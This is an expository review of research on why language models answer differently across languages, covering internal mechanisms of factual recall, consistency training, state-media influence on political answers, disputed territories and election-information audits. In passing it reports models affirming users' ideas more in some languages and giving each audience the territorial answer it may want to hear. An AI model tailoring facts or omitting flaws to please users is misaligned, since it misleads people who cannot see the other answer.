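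Researchers can also apply the output step after an earlier layer, such as layer 20 of 32, to see which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, used this technique, called the logit lens, on two open models, Meta's LLaMA2-7B and the small BLOOM-560M. They tested the models on 2,619 facts in up to 12 languages and ended each question with a phrase like "The answer is:" so that the next word should be the answer. At every layer, they recorded the rank of the correct answer, both in the language of the question and in English.

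In one example, LLaMA2 was given the Chinese prompt "加拿大的首都在哪里?答案是:" ("What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:"). Its middle layers favoured the correct answer in English, "Ottawa", but the model then wrote 多伦多 (Toronto).

The researchers also measured how similar the representations of different questions were at each layer. In LLaMA2, which has 32 layers, the two methods together suggest three stages:

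| From about layer | What changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | "Capital of Canada" and "official language of Spain" become less similar | The model works out what kind of fact the question is about |
| 12 | "Capital of Canada" and "capital of Spain" become less similar, and the correct answer rises in the ranking | The model retrieves the answer |
| 28 | "Capital of Canada" in English and in another language become less similar, and the English answer falls while its translation keeps rising | The model puts the answer into the language of the question |

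In the middle layers, the same question had very similar representations in English and in another language (about 0.8 out of a maximum of 1), even for a pair as different as English and Arabic. The logit lens showed mostly English words in LLaMA2's middle layers and a mixture of English, French, Spanish and German in BLOOM's. English made up 89.7% of LLaMA2's training text but 31.3% of BLOOM's, so whether the common description of models as "thinking in English" fits depends on what they were trained on.

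The logit lens shows what a representation contains, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took multiple-choice reading questions that Gemma 3 4B had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and copied the final token's representation from the successful run into the failed one. When they did this at layer 16 of 34, 22% of the answers were correct. At layer 17, 71% were correct, compared with 26%, about chance, when the representation came from a different question. By layer 17, then, the representation held the answer in a form that also worked in the other language.

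The answers in that test were single letters, which need no translation. In a translation task, where the model had to choose a language, a signal to write English appeared at layers 15 and 16, the content at layer 17, and the choice of a specific language other than English only around layer 24. Two other open models went through the same stages. Neither task required the model to recall a fact, so the experiment supports the general order of the stages but doesn't explain why recall fails.

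In 2025, Anthropic published similar evidence from a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, after tracing how it completed a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same internal features represented smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, and separate features determined the language of the answer. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. However, *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* found that larger open models were more accurate but still inconsistent, so a larger size alone does not make every fact available in every language.

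### Errors at the last step

Wang and colleagues then looked at questions that the models answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. On average, the correct answer rose in the ranking through the middle layers, much as it did when the model went on to answer correctly. In the final layers, a wrong answer in the target language overtook it. The researchers concluded that many errors happen when the model converts an answer it has already found into the target language.

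von Rad and colleagues saw the same thing in OLMo 2, a model trained mainly on English. In one Spanish example, "London" ranked high in the later layers, but the model failed to produce "Londres".

These results don't establish what share of errors arises at the last step. Wang and colleagues report average ranks, and a good average can include many questions for which the right answer never ranked near the top. They also compared every language with English, which leaves out facts that a model knows only in some other language, such as the ones Goldman and colleagues tested, which appear in only one language's Wikipedia.

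### Separate copies of a fact

A model may also store the same fact separately for each language, so it could have an English copy and no Hebrew one. To test this, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, altered a model's parameters so that it gave a false answer in one language, such as a wrong birthplace for Alan Turing, and then asked the same question in other languages. If all the languages draw on one stored fact, the model should now give the false answer in all of them.

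The researchers edited several open models with 7 billion parameters, replacing the correct answers for 500 facts with false ones in each of 13 languages. The false answers spread mainly between languages with the same script. When BLOOM-7B gave a fact correctly in one language, it also did so in a language with a different script 36% of the time on average, but an edit carried over between such languages only 8.4% of the time. Correct answers in two languages were also a poor sign that both relied on the same stored fact. For instance, most of the models gave the same facts correctly in Russian and English more often than in Russian and Ukrainian, but edits spread more easily among the languages in Cyrillic script.

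An edit made in English may fail to spread to Hebrew even if the model stored the original fact only once. Two of the three editing methods treat the middle layers as a memory that uses the representation of a name to look up associated facts. If the model represents Turing's name differently in Hebrew, the Hebrew question won't trigger the edit.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled what a model could learn in each language. They further trained a small English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian text. In the strictest version, they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 chosen facts before training. Any information the model then had in Persian about where Albert Einstein died, for example, would have to come from English. The test offered the correct answer and four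 plausible alternatives, so that the model couldn't succeed just by associating a Persian name with Iran.

Most of the facts the model had learned in English did not transfer to Persian. Facts about Iran and the Persian-speaking world hardly transferred, because their subjects were far rarer in the English text. This is good evidence that a model can learn a fact in one language without having it in another. But the model had only 572 million parameters. The strictest version of the test also removed every Persian sentence about a subject such as Einstein, so the model had no chance to learn how Persian writes his name. That version alone can't show whether the model lacked a fact or didn't recognize the name.

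Similar representations in a model's middle layers don't rule out separate copies of a fact for each language, because models can organise knowledge in similar ways without sharing it. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that were each trained on a single language and so had no stored facts in common. Researchers took the representation of a concept from an English model, rotated it and inserted it into a model of another language. In 85% of cases, the second model's prediction changed to the capital that matched the inserted concept. The figure was 98% when the representation came from the same model and about 50% when random numbers were inserted instead.

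### Names that do not match

A model has to recognise who or what a question is about before it can retrieve the fact. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail because they don't connect the names of the same person or place in different languages. They took the facts that Wang and colleagues had used and had 12 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters translate the names in them between all pairs of 17 languages. They then compared the results with the models' answers to the factual questions.

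The better a model translated the subjects' names between two languages, the more consistently it recalled facts in both (the correlation was above 0.7 for every model). If it could translate neither the subject nor the answer in either direction, it gave the right answer in both languages less than 10% of the time. Matching names across languages therefore seems almost necessary for consistent recall.

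However, being able to translate the names in a fact is far from enough. Llama 3.1 8B could translate at least one of the two names in at least one direction for 99% of facts, but it gave the right answer in both languages for only 60%. The test of names was lenient, since translating "Ottawa" counted even if the model failed on "Canada". The other 40% also include facts the model didn't know in either language. Even so, failing to connect the names at all can explain only a small part of this model's errors.

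### Facts in a few experts

Many recent large models use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token, so the model uses only some of its parameters at a time. GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, has 106 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token. In each of its 45 mixture-of-experts layers, the router selects 8 of 128 experts.

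Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used disagreement between languages to find the experts involved in recalling a fact. They asked a model the same question in dozens of languages, such as which species people most typically associate with the first stone tools (*Homo habilis*). They then looked for experts that the model used more in languages where it was right than in languages where it was wrong, leaving out experts that were active for many different questions. This identified about 20 experts per question, out of nearly 6,000. Finally, they switched those experts off and asked the question again.

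| Share of correct answers that became wrong (%) | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| After switching off the question's own experts | 48.0 | 35.5 |
| After switching off another question's experts | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| After switching off random experts | 5.0 | 4.4 |

A model must therefore use some of the same components to answer correctly in different languages, which makes a completely separate copy of the fact for each language unlikely. But more than half of the correct answers stayed correct, so the models often had another way to reach the fact. GLM lost the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions. Facts that a model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages were especially hard to remove.

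Making the model use the same experts more often did not produce correct answers where it had failed. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers had not supplied the information these experts needed. The experts may also help retrieve a fact without storing it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about a question that a model answers correctly in English and wrongly in another language:

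| Explanation | Is the right answer visible in the middle layers? | Does an edit made in English carry over? | Does adding the English name help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last step fails | Yes | Into the middle layers, but perhaps not into the answer | Little |
| The other language has no copy of the fact | No | No | Only if it leads the model to the English copy |
| The model doesn't connect the names | No | No | Yes |

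The first test separates failures at the last step from the other two kinds of failure. The logit lens results show that last-step failures exist, and the Persian experiment shows that other facts never become available in the second language at all. Missing copies and unmatched names are much harder to separate, because even the third test can give the same result for both. More than one explanation can also apply to the same model. For example, a model could fail to recognise a rare name in Korean and mistranslate a common answer into Spanish.

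### Bypassing the last layers or adding an English name

Repairing one stage also tests how many errors arise there. Wang and colleagues tried to repair the last stage by replacing the model's final layers with a simple formula for each language. They worked out each formula from questions the model had answered correctly. It converts the representation at a late layer (30 of 32 in LLaMA2) directly into the final one. The formula is *f*(*h*) = *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the representation at the late layer and *W* and *b* are sets of fixed numbers.

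The shortcut raised LLaMA2's average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% and BLOOM's from 43.2% to 51.7%, removing about 15% of each model's errors. Some of the remaining errors may also arise at the last step, because such a simple formula can't fix everything. The gain confirms that the last step causes errors, but not that it causes most of them. Translating each question into English with Google Translate, and the answer back, gave LLaMA2 an accuracy of only 53.9%.

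Liu and colleagues instead made their repair in the question, by adding the subject's English name. For example, they changed フランス to フランス (France) in the Japanese question about its capital. In the table, consistency is the share of facts a model gets right in both languages, out of those it gets right in at least one of the two.

| | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Consistency before (%) | Consistency after (%) |
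|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51 | 58 | 51 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73 | 76 | 78 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 76 | 74 | 82 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 27 | 31 | 27 | 28 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43 | 56 | 39 | 55 |

OLMo 2 13B gained the most. It was trained mainly on English, so it probably contains many facts that it can't retrieve from a foreign name. Among the multilingual models, the larger ones gained less, which suggests that names are a smaller problem in the largest models, though they may still matter for obscure subjects. In the tests by Goldman and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash also did better when the prompt gave the title of the relevant Wikipedia article.

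Adding the English name is the only fix here that ordinary users can make themselves, if they know it. Replacing the original name with the English one usually helped less, and it reduced OLMo 2 1B's consistency from 27% to 24%.

Adding the name removed about a sixth of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, and the shortcut removed roughly the same share of LLaMA2's. The two repairs act at opposite ends of the process and each left most errors in place, which fits a mixture of causes better than a single one.

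### Steering and other corrections inside the model

Steering changes a model's internal representations while it runs. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Alexander Manev used it to try to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The questions had more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of someone who has two. He compared the model's representations of answers it preferred in English with those of answers it preferred in the other language, calculated a direction from the difference, and added that direction to the model's representations as it answered.

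Steering brought the English answers closer to those in the other language in eight of nine comparisons. So did telling the model to answer from the perspective of someone from the other language's population. Prompting was the best method overall, because steering risked damaging other knowledge and needed different settings for each language, chosen from 48 layers and 15 strengths. An English prompt could bring out the answers typical of another language, so at least some inconsistency comes from which known answer the model selects. The experiment provides little evidence about facts that a model can't recall in a language at all.

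Other methods try to make representations in a weaker language more like English ones. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, moving small models' representations towards the space the languages share improved their reasoning. But in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an existing method of this kind on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and found almost no difference on two multiple-choice tests. On a test of factual recall, the method lowered accuracy in all three models, by up to 16 points. Its inventors had reported gains, and the new results may differ because the method is sensitive to its settings.

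*Fair Fact-Checking* corrects a model's representations of claims it has to judge true or false. It subtracts the average representation for the claim's language, rotates the result and adds the English average. Rotation alone achieved 74% of the full improvement and replacing the average alone achieved 43%, so their effects overlap. A correction in the lowest 30% of layers rarely worked best. A simple classifier reading the representations in those layers was also worse at separating true from false claims in languages other than English (0.76, against about 0.90 in higher layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The correction therefore works best where the model already holds information about whether a claim is true.

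Such repairs may be difficult because researchers cannot always change a model's output by altering a signal they can read clearly. Qian and Scherrer found this using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a representation down into a small number of active features. The features clearly showed the late choice between related target languages, but changing the final token's representation did not change the language the model wrote. The earlier signal to write English was easy to manipulate, though it was barely visible in the features.

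### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer in every language. To compare ways of doing this, von Rad and colleagues built PolyFact, a set of 58,807 multiple-choice questions from Wikidata in 12 languages. They tested four methods on two models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5:

- SFT trains the model on the correct answers in each language separately.
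- DCO trains it to rank the possible answers in the same order in every language, without telling it which is right.
- CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English as a guide for the other languages.
- GRPO, in the version the researchers designed, has the model answer each question in all 12 languages. It rewards each correct answer and gives a bonus if all 12 are correct.

The table gives each model's original score and the change in points after training. The first two columns cover new PolyFact questions, and the last covers a broader exam. Free recall means writing the answer without a list of options.

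| | PolyFact accuracy, high-resource languages | PolyFact RankC | Free recall | Global MMLU, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2, before** | 46.7 | 57.3 | 24.6 | 35.2 |
| SFT | +4.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 | −1.1 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +5.9 | +6.3 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +1.6 | +11.8 | −1.5 |
| GRPO | +2.7 | −0.1 | +8.4 | −0.1 |
| **Qwen2.5, before** | 54.2 | 62.4 | 47.7 | 50.1 |
| SFT | +6.9 | +3.3 | +2.8 | −2.9 |
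| DCO | +5.2 | +5.9 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.1 | +5.6 | −3.2 |
| GRPO | +5.2 | +1.6 | +9.4 | −2.1 |

No method was best on every measure. SFT helped most with questions in the format used in training, but much less when the models had to write their own answers. DCO made the rankings most consistent but did not improve Qwen's free recall. Using English as the guide worked best for OLMo, which is by far strongest in English, while GRPO worked best for Qwen. All four methods slightly lowered scores on the broader exam in low-resource languages.

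Free recall matters most to chatbot users, and the gains in free recall suggest that the models already had many of the facts. With GRPO, OLMo's free recall also rose by an average of 5.9 points in ten languages outside the training, although it fell in Greek and Hebrew. Training first on parallel translations of talks reduced free recall by 5 to 12 points in both models.

The models remained very inconsistent after these improvements. The best method raised the share of PolyFact test questions that Qwen answered correctly in all 12 languages from 5.3% to only 11.8%. After GRPO, OLMo had 38% more neurons that respond mainly to English, and about a third fewer for Bengali and for Swahili. OLMo may have become more consistent partly by relying more on English, though the researchers did not test whether these neurons caused the improvement.

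Qi and colleagues also found DCO the most dependable method. It increased consistency by 6 to 20 points in all three of their models on all three tests. But training on one kind of question helped little with other kinds unless the answers had the same format, so the models had probably not learned a general way to share knowledge between languages.

More consistency between languages is not always better, because some questions have different right answers in different places. For example, if a model takes a question in Japanese to be about Japan, its answer on whether to tip in a restaurant should differ from its answer in some other languages. Qi and colleagues found that consistency training did not generally remove such differences on multiple-choice questions. But when the models wrote their own answers, accuracy on questions about local customs fell slightly in languages other than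 English.

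## Political questions asked in Chinese and in English

A model that is fluent in two languages and has learned the same facts in both can still answer a political question differently in each, because the texts it learned from disagree. An answer about Crimea, for example, could mention that Russia has controlled it since 2014, that most countries regard it as part of Ukraine, or that most of its residents are ethnic Russians.

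| Kind of difference | Answer in one language | Answer in another |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Russia controls Crimea | Ukraine controls Crimea |
| Selection of true facts | Mentions only that most residents are ethnic Russians | Mentions only that most countries regard Crimea as Ukrainian |
| Judgement | The annexation was justified | The annexation was unjustified |

Anyone can check a factual error against a reference work. A one-sided selection of facts is harder to notice because every sentence in it is true, and a judgement has no agreed answer to check it against. Most studies of political answers don't separate errors, selection and judgements. They compare how favourable two answers are to a government, and any of the three can make one answer more favourable.

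*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that governments influence chatbots they don't control, because text from state-controlled media ends up in training data. Five of the paper's six studies concern China.

### State media in training data

The researchers collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles to suggest copying. Among documents that mentioned a particular political leader or institution, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

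Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this wording reached the dataset through other websites. Most of the matching documents repeat only parts of a state article, and some may just use the same official phrases. But the researchers think the 1.64% underestimates the state's influence, because their two collections contain only some of the text it scripts or selects and almost none of the writing it influences indirectly. The share was higher when they looked for matches with China's state news agency and state television instead. Using the same method, they also found 12 times as many documents that overlapped with the scripted and app articles as with Chinese Wikipedia.

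AI companies rarely publish their training data, so the second study tested what commercial models had memorised. The researchers gave OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of state media. The models came close to the original ending for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The models were therefore probably trained on this material, but the test doesn't show that it affected their political answers.

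China is unlikely to be the only country whose state media influences models. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries and in 114 languages in the text used to train them.

### Adding state media to a model's training

The third study is the only one that directly tests whether state media changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version received scripted news, another received unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third received general web text. All versions then had the same post-training in English. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, they answered as follows:

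| Added text | Answer, in brief |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds power |
| General web text | Yes, the Communist Party leads the state |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

After a model was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, a judge model rated its answers to questions about China as more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. The scripted articles also made answers more favourable in other languages, especially in Japanese and in the traditional Chinese used in Taiwan, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese used on the mainland.

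The versions differed only in the added text, so the experiment supports the conclusion that training on scripted news made this model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government. It doesn't establish how large the effect is in a commercial model, because companies mix such articles into far more text. Llama 2's training included little other Chinese text to counterbalance the new articles, which came last, when training text tends to have the most influence.

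### Comparing the answers in two languages

If state media has influenced commercial models too, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China in both languages. The researchers translated each pair into one language so that nine assistants could compare the answers without knowing which was originally Chinese. The assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 52.8% for questions about other subjects, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

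When a judge model replaced the assistants, the figures ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, with GPT-4o at 84.0%. Answers about Russia and North Korea also tended to be more favourable in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

The fifth study used real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, including 822 that people had put to ChatGPT in Chinese, and also found that every model answered more favourably in Chinese. In half of a sample of political requests from the same collection of chats, people wanted text for purposes such as school essays or work, so a slanted answer may reach other readers. The models tested were from 2023 and 2024, but the team later repeated the comparison with newer ones and found the same result in all of them.

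This is strong evidence that the language of a question changes the answer, but weaker evidence that state media is the reason. Chinese authors who follow no script may also write more favourably about their country than foreigners do. Censorship also removes critical text, which would make the training data more favourable even if it contained no scripted articles. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their results has other possible explanations, but argue that state media control best explains the results as a whole. The percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, but not how large the differences were or which answer was more accurate.

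The company that makes a model can affect its political answers more than the language of the question does. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions, in English as well as in Chinese. Chinese law requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content, and *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes these restrictions from biases that a model learns from its training text. Asking a censored model in English may therefore not avoid the censorship.

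Chinese models also differ from one another. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, then listed documented areas of abuse.

### Other countries and the war in Ukraine

In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Norway. Four models answered 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more likely the models were to give the more favourable answer in its own language. For countries with the freest media, the answers were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly less favourable in the national one.

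This pattern is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways. But the pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so these languages don't simply make models more positive about every government.

A newer study, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), covers far more languages but only one subject, the war in Ukraine. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with 20 statements about the war in 112 languages. The statements came in pairs. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement was that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and the pro-Ukrainian statement was that Ukraine was justified in seeking to join. The score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average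 agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin (simplified) | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, even Russian, but how far they leaned varied widely. Chupilkin matched countries with their official languages and found that the models leaned less towards Ukraine in the languages of countries where the public viewed Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). They leaned more towards Ukraine in the languages of countries whose governments had given it more aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41).

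Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training text may be responsible. Poor comprehension could also explain part of the pattern, because a model that understands a language badly will score closer to zero. For example, if a model that would otherwise score −60 misreads a quarter of the statements and agrees equally with both sides on those, its score becomes −45, which looks like greater sympathy for Russia. This could help explain the result in Sango, a language with very little digital text, and nobody independently checked the translations. But it can't explain why answers in Russian and Mandarin, which have plenty of text, favour Ukraine less than answers in Swedish do.

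### Disputed territories

The answer to a question about which country a territory belongs to often depends on whether "belongs to" means control or legal right. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced BorderLines, a set of 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages about 251 disputed territories. Each question asks which claimant a territory belongs to, in English and in the claimants' own languages. For example, GPT-4 was asked in Spanish, Arabic and English whether Ceuta, a city on the North African coast, is a territory of Spain or Morocco.

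For the 161 territories that a single country controls, the researchers compared how often the model named that country when asked in its language and when asked in a rival's. The bias score is the difference between the two figures as a percentage of the second. They also told GPT-4 to begin its answers "As a UN peacekeeper" or "As a citizen of" the country whose language they were using. The table gives all figures in %:

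| Instruction to GPT-4 | Names the controlling country, in its own language | Names the controlling country, in a rival's language | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 76.9 | 63.2 | 22 |
| UN peacekeeper | 74.6 | 67.7 | 10 |
| Citizen | 80.6 | 60.3 | 34 |

The peacekeeper role halved the average bias but made some answers less consistent between languages. Without a role, GPT-4 said in both Hebrew and Arabic that the Golan Heights belong to Israel, which controls them, although most countries regard them as Syrian. As a peacekeeper, it named Israel in Hebrew and Syria in Arabic. When asked about Taiwan without a role, it named the island's own government in both Chinese scripts. As a peacekeeper, it named the People's Republic of China, but only in simplified characters.

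The forced choice exaggerates the disagreement, because GPT-4's full answers mentioned the dispute in both languages. It assigned Crimea to Russia when asked in Russian, but added that other countries recognise it as Ukrainian. When asked in Ukrainian, it assigned Crimea to Ukraine and mentioned the illegal annexation.

Asking a model questions in a country's language doesn't always produce answers that favour that country. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) asked about disputes between South Korea, China and Japan. The answers often supported South Korea when the questions were in Korean, but rarely supported Japan when the questions were in Japanese.

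In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) tested 17 models with ten questions about Taiwan, asked in Chinese and English. GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English, which Ko takes as a sign that its makers deliberately aim propaganda at foreigners. But the Chinese questions used traditional characters, so the model may have drawn more on text from Taiwan. Ten questions is also a very small sample. Even if language had no effect, four differing results would all favour the same language about one time in eight.

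In the test by Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, an answer passed only if it acknowledged the island's sovereignty. This treats one position in a dispute as correct, so the scores combine factual errors with political disagreement. Ko reports language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but two of those 15, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 Max, scored the same in both languages.

*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, a follow-up to BorderLines, found that models answered more consistently and with less bias when they first read documents in several languages rather than only in the language of the question. This suggests that a chatbot searching the web only in the user's language misses this benefit.

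### Warmer in Hindi, stricter in Russian

Language also affects how a model treats the user. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* examined 309,815 conversations in 20 languages in which people had asked Claude for something subjective, such as advice. Claude labelled each conversation for the presence of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers reduced these values to four scales, based on which ones tended to occur together. One scale runs from warmth to rigour. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the users expressed.

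Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite and playful and more often affirmed people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and may come away with different impressions of its quality. If the Hindi answer leaves out a flaw that the Russian one mentions, the answers differ in the facts they include as well as in tone.

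The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation in values that remains after these adjustments. The Decoder, a news site, points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels, and that Anthropic couldn't fully rule out that the labelling varied by language. Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes the differences or how many of them users would want.

### One answer for everyone or answers for each audience

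Li and colleagues accept that a model may adapt to a user's cultural norms, but they object when it gives people different facts about a territory depending on the language they use. Such a model tells people what they may want to hear and deepens the divisions between them. Most users never see the answer given in the other language, so they can't tell when an answer is one-sided. Waight and colleagues add that a chatbot hides where a claim comes from. Someone who reads a claim in a government newspaper knows who published it, but the same claim in a chatbot's answer looks like an independent assessment.

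Language is also a poor guide to what users need. Swiss citizens vote on the same national proposals whichever language they speak. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, a Llama model answered yes to 54% of these proposals in French and 94% in Italian, a difference that nothing about Italian-speaking voters could justify.

One objection to making models give the same answer in every language is that it would probably be the answer they now give in English, because English dominates the training text. That answer has its own biases. Companies could make answers match by secretly translating every question into English, but Waight and colleagues note that this would remove only the visible symptom of institutional influence. Consistency also doesn't guarantee fairness. Qwen3 Max was consistent on Ko's test because it failed all ten questions in both languages.

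This is a strong objection to imposing one judgement on everyone, but not to giving everyone the same facts. A model can say in any language who controls Crimea, which country most governments recognise as its owner, and what each side argues.

Adapting answers to the user's language is most justified when the right answer depends on where the user lives. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that health systems and expectations about treatment differ between cultures, so a different answer in another language isn't necessarily a mistake. Politeness norms differ too, and the blunt criticism that a Russian speaker expects might seem rude to a Hindi speaker.

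The main reply, made in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026), is that a model should adapt to the user's situation instead of the language. If users say they are from Mexico, the model should answer with Mexico in mind whether they write in Spanish or English. Many people don't say where they live, so language is sometimes the best clue. Japanese is a fairly good clue, but Spanish and Arabic are poor ones because people speak them in many countries. A model can also ask users where they live.

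Adapting answers to the audience creates a further problem on political questions. Where the state controls the media, the answers people expect depend partly on what the state has let them read. A chatbot that matched those expectations would extend the censorship to people who may have turned to the chatbot to get around it.

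## Elections, news and health questions put to chatbots

Exams and factual quizzes usually test a model directly, but the public uses chatbots, which combine a model with other software, often including web search. When a chatbot searches the web, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the model reads them and writes an answer, often with links. The language of the question can affect each step. Researchers who audit chatbots ask the kinds of questions the public asks and check the answers, but they can seldom see which step caused an error.

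### Voting rules in English and Spanish

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested models from six companies on US elections. Their study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, was for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies disinformation. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as "Can someone else return my ballot for me in Arizona?", and 5 leading ones, such as "Why is Michigan against cleaning its voter rolls?" In June 2026 they asked every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available, and collected 2,400 answers.

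The researchers first compiled a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources. A language model then compared the 1,800 answers to these questions with the official information and pointed out possible faults, and seven analysts assigned the grades (share of answers in %):

| Grade | Meaning | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | A voter could act on it | 71 | 55 |
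| Ambiguous or incomplete | The main point is right, but a voter who relied on it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected | 16 | 27 |
| Outdated or inaccurate | It gives old rules as current, or contradicts the official information | 12 | 18 |

Most of the 16-point gap came from missing information. Spanish answers more often left out a deadline or failed to mention that voters without the required identification may be able to cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm it should count. When the question was whether people can vote by mail in a particular state, 77% of English answers were complete, compared with 42% of Spanish ones. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Literal translation also caused errors, such as confusing polling places with county election offices.

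Every model did worse in Spanish, but by very different amounts. The table gives the percentage of answers that were accurate and complete. Gemini's Spanish figure is an estimate based on the overall average.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84 | about 62 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 63 | 40 |
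| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 |

GPT-5.5 was more reliable in Spanish than four of the other chatbots were in English, so for a Spanish speaker, the choice of chatbot mattered more than the choice of language. Gemini was nearly as reliable as GPT-5.5 in English but about 20 points behind it in Spanish.

Each figure in the table is based on 150 answers, and the researchers asked each question only once. GPT-5.5's drop of 11 answers could be due to chance, but the overall gap is much too large for chance to explain. The researchers chose the ten states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so accuracy is probably higher in the country as a whole.

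Some errors had little to do with language. Arizona gives voters a few days to confirm a mail-ballot signature that does not match their record. A temporary law sets the limit at five calendar days for the 2026 elections, but every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days. After an election on Tuesday 3 November, the deadline is Sunday the 8th, but a voter who believed the chatbot might wait until Tuesday the 10th. Since models from five companies made the same mistake, de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that up-to-date information was hard to find online.

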